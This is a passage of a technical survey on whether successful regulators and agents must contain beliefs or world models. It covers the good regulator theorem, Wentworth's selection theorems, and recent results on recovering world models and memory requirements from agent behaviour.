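Another approach is to start from a system that succeeds at a task and ask whether its success implies that it has a model of its environment. In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed in the title of a paper that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They meant, roughly, that the regulator behaves like a simplified version of the system, with its responses corresponding to the system's states.

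Their proof does not fully establish this claim because, as Virgo and colleagues point out, it covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex". Suppose two responses to the same state of the system lead to the same good outcome. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between them does its job perfectly, but the system's state does not determine its response, so it need not be a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. Researchers in artificial life have also built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

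The internal model principle, a related idea from control engineering, is that a controller that keeps cancelling a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues interpreted this principle in terms of beliefs, but they had to assume that the controller can fully observe what it controls. The theorem that Virgo and colleagues proved in 2025 does not require this assumption.

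In this setting, the system and its environment are both deterministic. Let Y be the set of system states and W the set of environment states. At each step, the system outputs an action determined by its current state y. That action and the environment's current state w determine the environment's next state w' and an input s to the system. The system then moves to a new state y', determined by y and s.

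The observer chooses a *good set* G of acceptable pairs (y,w). Because G consists of pairs, it can cover a device that regulates a room or an organism that regulates its own temperature. A *regulating set* R is a non-empty part of G that the system and environment never leave once in it. The system is a good regulator if a regulating set exists.

From R the observer obtains a belief map whose values are sets of possibilities, not probability distributions:

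ψ(y) = {w : (y,w) is in R}.

The set ψ(y) contains the environment states that the system in state y is interpreted as considering possible. The map ψ is consistent if, whenever w is in ψ(y), the next environment state w' is in ψ(y'), where y' is the system's next state. In other words, if the old belief includes the actual environment state, so does the new one. A second map, φ(y) = {w : (y,w) is in G}, gives the environment states in which the ascribed goal is met.

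The theorem is an equivalence. R is a regulating set exactly when ψ is consistent, at least one ψ(y) is non-empty, and ψ(y) lies inside φ(y) for every y. The proof compares the definitions:

- "w is in ψ(y)" means that (y,w) is in R. Consistency therefore means that if (y,w) is in R, so is (y',w'), which is to say that the system and environment never leave R.
- R is non-empty exactly when some ψ(y) is non-empty.
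- R lies inside G exactly when every ψ(y) lies inside φ(y).

So every good regulator can be read as having beliefs about its environment, updating them consistently, and always believing that its goal is met. The proof is short because ψ contains the same information as R. For the same reason, we learn nothing from the theorem about the regulator's interior except that it regulates.

The observer can also choose among different regulating sets, which give different beliefs. W need not be the real environment, so a system that would succeed in some imaginary environment can be interpreted as having a model of that environment.

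### A thermostat, a timer and a doorstop

For example, suppose a thermostat controls a room whose temperature can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the good temperatures are 1 and 2. The temperature rises by 1 when the heater is on and falls by 1 when it is off, but it can't go above 3 or below 0. After each change, the thermostat reads the new temperature and switches the heater on if the reading is 1 or less and off otherwise.

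If the heater is on at temperature 1, the room warms to 2 and the heater goes off. The room then cools to 1 and the heater comes on again. The other two combinations with a good temperature do not last: with the heater on at 2 the temperature rises to 3, and with the heater off at 1 it falls to 0. The only regulating set is therefore

R = {(on,1), (off,2)}.

The belief map gives ψ(on) = {1} and ψ(off) = {2}, so the thermostat is interpreted as believing that the temperature is 1 when it is "on" and 2 when it is "off". When it is "on", the ascribed belief implies that heating will bring the temperature to 2. The reading is then 2, and the thermostat switches to "off", for which the ascribed belief is correct.

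This interpretation is not trivial, because the belief changes with the state, but it requires very little of the thermostat. A timer that ignores the temperature and switches the heater on and off at alternate steps has the same regulating set, and so the same ascribed beliefs. The two differ only outside that set. If the heater is on at temperature 2, the thermostat overshoots to 3 and then settles into the good range, while the timer alternates between 3 and 2 forever. The thermostat uses its temperature readings to recover, but the belief map does not capture this.

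Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to show how trivial a model can be. The doorstop has one internal state, one action and one input, yet it regulates the door by staying where it is. Its single state corresponds to the belief that the environment is somewhere in the regulating set, and this belief never changes, however complicated the environment is. Because the theorem allows such trivial models, it covers the apparent counterexamples from artificial life.

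Conant and Ashby concluded that it was pointless to design a regulator without first building a model. Virgo and colleagues reject this conclusion because a doorstop can be designed without one. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who follows clues and eliminates suspects. The beliefs ascribed to the detective would change with what the detective finds out. Virgo and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely a system is "intertwined" with its environment, but do not define this formally.

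## Does good performance force a system to have belief-like internal states?

An observer can ascribe beliefs to every good regulator, even one as simple as a doorstop, so results of that kind reveal little about a system's interior. Other research looks for tasks that only systems with certain internal features can do well. In 2021 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a programme to find results of this second kind and named them selection theorems. A selection theorem gives the properties that a system must have, or probably has, if evolution, training or a designer selected it for doing well at some task.

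### The agent-like structure problem

The programme's most ambitious question is whether a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of outcomes is very likely to contain a world model and a search process that uses the model to find plans. Wentworth calls this the agent-like structure problem. A positive answer would have to show that the model and the search process are separable parts, each with a narrow connection to the rest of the system. The search process takes in a problem and returns a plan, and the world model answers queries. It would also have to cover environments with hidden states, since the real world has them.

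Most existing theorems are behavioural, meaning they show only that a system acts as if it had a model. A structural theorem would show that the system contains a model and uses it to produce its actions. The coherence theorems of decision theory, for example, show that if an agent's choices obey certain axioms, an observer can construct probabilities and utilities that reproduce those choices, but the agent may never compute them. Conant and Ashby's theorem is also behavioural.

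Good performance alone probably can't establish that a system has belief-like internal states. Suppose one program builds a world model from its evidence and then searches for a plan. A second program starts with a rough plan, samples a few possible worlds that fit the evidence, improves the plan slightly against them, discards them and repeats. Given enough time, the second program should reach much the same plan, but it never stores a model that sums up the evidence. It would generally need more computation, so a theorem might exclude it by limiting a system's size or running time. A theorem can also assume something about the system's internal structure from the start.

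Wentworth's "gooder regulator" theorem assumes that the regulator has two stages. The first observes something about the system to be regulated and stores a summary. The second receives the summary and one of many possible tasks, then acts. If the regulator does as well as possible on every task in a varied enough set, and the summary contains nothing superfluous, the summary must be equivalent to the posterior, the probability of each state of the system given the first stage's observations.

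Suppose a device watches some tosses of one of the two coins from earlier, equally likely to be A or B, and stores a summary. It then chooses between betting that the coin is A and entering a lottery, whose chance of winning it learns only after storing the summary. When +1 is ahead by one toss, the probability of A is 0.75, and when +1 is ahead by two, it is 0.9. If the lottery's chance is 0.8, the device should enter the lottery in the first case and bet on A in the second, so a summary that merges the cases will sometimes lead to the worse choice. For any two different posteriors, a lottery's chance could fall between them, so the device needs a different summary for each posterior. The smallest summary that works is the number k stored by the difference counter.

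This conclusion is about the regulator's internal states, but it depends on the assumption that all information passes through a bottleneck. The theorem doesn't show that successful systems will have such a bottleneck.

### What the 2021 test contributes

The consistency equation constrains a machine's internal states and how they change, so unlike purely behavioural theorems, it offers a precise candidate for what "has beliefs" could mean in a structural theorem. But showing only that a system has a consistent interpretation would be a weak conclusion, because every machine has at least a trivial one. Someone looking for agent-like structure would also want four properties that Virgo and colleagues did not require in 2021: the beliefs should change with the evidence, be determined by the system rather than chosen by the observer, be accurate, and play a part in choosing actions.

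The 2025 regulator theorem partly closes the gap on accuracy. If the observer uses the real environment as the model, the ascribed beliefs never rule out the environment's actual state while the system and environment stay in the regulating set. The other three gaps remain. The beliefs can still be as trivial as the doorstop's, and they still depend on which regulating set the observer chooses. The theorem also guarantees that the system's actions fit its ascribed beliefs, but this follows from how the observer constructs those beliefs, so it is not evidence that anything inside the system uses them.

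### Recovering a world model from behaviour

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a more demanding premise to reach a stronger conclusion about accuracy. It considers an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of P, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s', for every s, a and s'.

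Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth at most n, its probability of success is at least (1 - δ) times the best possible. The theorem also assumes that the agent never chooses at random.

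The proof recovers P from the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose a transition has probability P = 0.3. The agent must try the action ten times, aiming for either at most r successful transitions or more than r, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. For r = 2, the chance of at most two successes is 0.38, so an optimal agent aims for more than two. For r = 3, the chance of at most three is 0.65, so it aims for at most three. The switch at 3 shows that P is near 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 might switch at 2 instead, because 0.38 is more than 60 per cent of the 0.62 chance of getting more than two successes. The estimate is therefore less precise when the agent performs worse, but increasing the number of trials improves it.

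The general bound on the error of the estimate is

|estimate - P| ≤ √(2P(1 - P) / ((n - 1)(1 - δ))).

With P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 201, the error is at most 0.053. For any failure rate below 1, the bound shrinks as depth increases, although the relative error can stay large for rare transitions. But if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve in the next step, its choices give no useful bounds on P.

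Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of these agents. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The recovered model must match the true environment, whereas the models in the 2021 test need not. But the procedure recovers it by comparing the agent's choices across many goals. The agent's internal workings determine those choices, so they must contain the information in the model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show where that information is or that the agent uses it to plan.

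A variant of the theorem comes closer to ascribing beliefs. It assumes that the agent performs well by the standards of its own model, which may be false. The same procedure then recovers that model with the same error bound. However, this variant assumes that the agent has a model, whereas the original theorem derives the existence of one from the agent's competence.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, if their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two options always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices carry no information. With the same values as before (P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and depth 201), the error bound rises from 0.053 to about 0.079. For agents that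 do not randomise, the paper also shows that goals offering a choice between two sequences are enough to recover the model.

The result still holds when the agent cannot see the environment's true state, even if all states look the same to it. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states. After the first step, the agent can do as well as possible by acting at random, and it may reach a goal without knowing it. Its knowledge of P affects only its first choice, so the theorem does not show that the agent keeps track of a hidden state as evidence arrives, which Bayesian filtering requires. Cifuentes points out that if goals refer only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent may not need to know the transition probabilities.

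Few real agents are equally competent at everything. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that this is a problem of principle for one class of agents, those whose choices are not random and depend only on the goal and the current state. Unless such an agent is optimal, no failure rate below 1 holds for goals of every depth. They therefore assess each transition separately, using only goals whose best success rate depends on that transition. For failure rates below one half, the bound is

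|estimate - P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 - 2δ)) + δP(1 - P) / (1 - 2δ).

The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second stays fixed, at 0.031 for P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1. The model again comes from behaviour, and it must match the environment only for the transitions that pass. Deciding whether a transition passes also requires the true value of P, so the procedure can check an agent only against a known environment.

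### What memory must keep apart

When the current observation doesn't settle what to do, an agent has to draw on its past. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses this to derive requirements on the agent's memory. Memory here can be any function of the agent's history, provided that the agent's choices depend on that history only through it. The agent bets on whether an event will follow a given sequence of actions, and it may choose at random. Its regret is the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible. The theorems require only that this regret be low on average.

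For example, suppose an agent has to bet on the next toss of one of the two coins. The histories +1, +1, +1, -1 and +1, -1, -1, -1 end in the same observation, but the probability that +1 comes next is 0.7 after the first and 0.3 after the second. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, it must bet the same way after both. Betting on +1 is best after the first history, but after the second it wins with probability 0.3 instead of the possible 0.7, a shortfall of 57 per cent. The average regret over the two histories is 29 per cent, and choosing between the bets at random does not reduce it.

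In general, suppose a pair of histories and a bet are drawn at random. Let q be the probability that the memory merges the two histories and the event has probability at least 0.5 + g after one and at most 0.5 - g after the other. The average regret is then at least 2gq / (1 + 2g). In the example, g is 0.2 and q is 1. Low regret therefore limits how often memory can merge histories that call for opposite bets. Unlike the theorem of Richens and colleagues, this result is about memory, and the distinctions it requires must match real differences in the environment.

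These distinctions can be much coarser than a Bayesian posterior. When +1 is one ahead, the next toss is +1 with probability 0.625, and when it is two ahead, with probability 0.7. The best bet is the same in both cases, so memory can merge them without making the bets worse. Nayebi proved that even perfect answers to such bets do not generally reveal the underlying probabilities. They can be recovered if the agent must also compare the event with lotteries of various known probabilities, as in the example for the gooder regulator. With K evenly spaced lotteries and average regret d, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2d + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and a regret of 0.01, this bound is 0.0225, which means a typical error of at most 0.15.

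Nayebi also derives a result called informational modularity. If the bets fall into separate groups, low regret limits the merging of histories within each group. This is weaker than the separation required in Wentworth's problem, because a single undivided memory could keep all these distinctions between histories.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that must work in several environments without being told which one it is in. Suppose that in two environments every near-optimal agent is likely to reach the same state, but the best actions there are different. If one agent comes close enough to the best possible performance in both, its memory on reaching that state must have a different probability distribution in each. The agent's goal and observed state are the same in both, so it must use its memory to act differently. The theorem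 shows this only for the distinction between these two environments.

The memory need not contain a model of either environment, since a simple label would be enough. Yamin and colleagues derive a model only by also assuming that the memory holds enough information to estimate how well each action would serve a set of additional goals, which test what each action leads to. An observer could then approximately decode the environment's local transition probabilities from the memory, but only as finely as the additional goals test them.

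They also trained neural networks on a small maze in which a corridor leads to a fork. In half the cases the controls for "up" and "down" are swapped, and the network can detect this only by trying them. Networks without memory reached the correct end 19 per cent of the time, less than the 50 per cent they could have achieved by choosing at random at the fork. Networks with memory succeeded 75 to 88 per cent of the time, and a memoryless network that received as input whether the controls were swapped always succeeded.

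The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell from a network's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit to the fork, its accuracy was 48 per cent, about chance. After a network entered one arm and returned, accuracy was 97 to 100 per cent for the networks with memory and 50 per cent for those without. In one type of network with memory, a decoder predicted the next position at the fork with an error of 17 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for always guessing the most common position.

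These numbers fit both a network that updates a belief and one that sets a flag. Movement in the maze is deterministic, so a single attempt to go up or down reveals whether the controls are swapped. The correct probability that they are swapped is one half before the attempt and zero or one afterwards. The experiment therefore can't show whether a network would hold an intermediate degree of belief, such as 0.75, and revise it correctly.

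### From separate memories to Bayesian updates

Cifuentes, Nayebi, and Yamin and colleagues do not cite the 2021 paper. Virgo and colleagues cite Richens and colleagues and suggest that their own approach could provide theoretical groundwork for extracting world models from trained agents. So far, the relation between the consistency equation and the theorems on memory is only a comparison.

The main difference is that the theorems on memory concern which histories an agent must tell apart, while the consistency equation concerns how one internal state leads to the next. For even-money bets on the two coins, an agent only needs to know which input is ahead. Nayebi's definition allows a memory that holds only this, because memory can be any function of the whole history. But a machine that stored nothing else could not bet well at every step, because when +1 is ahead and a -1 arrives, it would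 need to know whether the lead was one or more to update its record.

In an ideal case, the two approaches are compatible. Suppose a deterministic machine updates its state after each input, and its state always determines the correct posterior for its real environment. Because the posterior after each new input is the Bayesian update of the previous one, the consistency equation holds for every state the machine reaches, with the real environment as the model. This interpretation is accurate, and it is also non-trivial if the evidence ever changes the posterior.

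The belief interpretation still need not be unique. A machine that records its entire input history meets the condition, but an observer can also interpret it as starting from any other prior and updating under any other model. Real agents may not meet the condition, because an agent can have low average regret even if its memory merges some histories that have different posteriors. No single belief can then be correct for the merged state.
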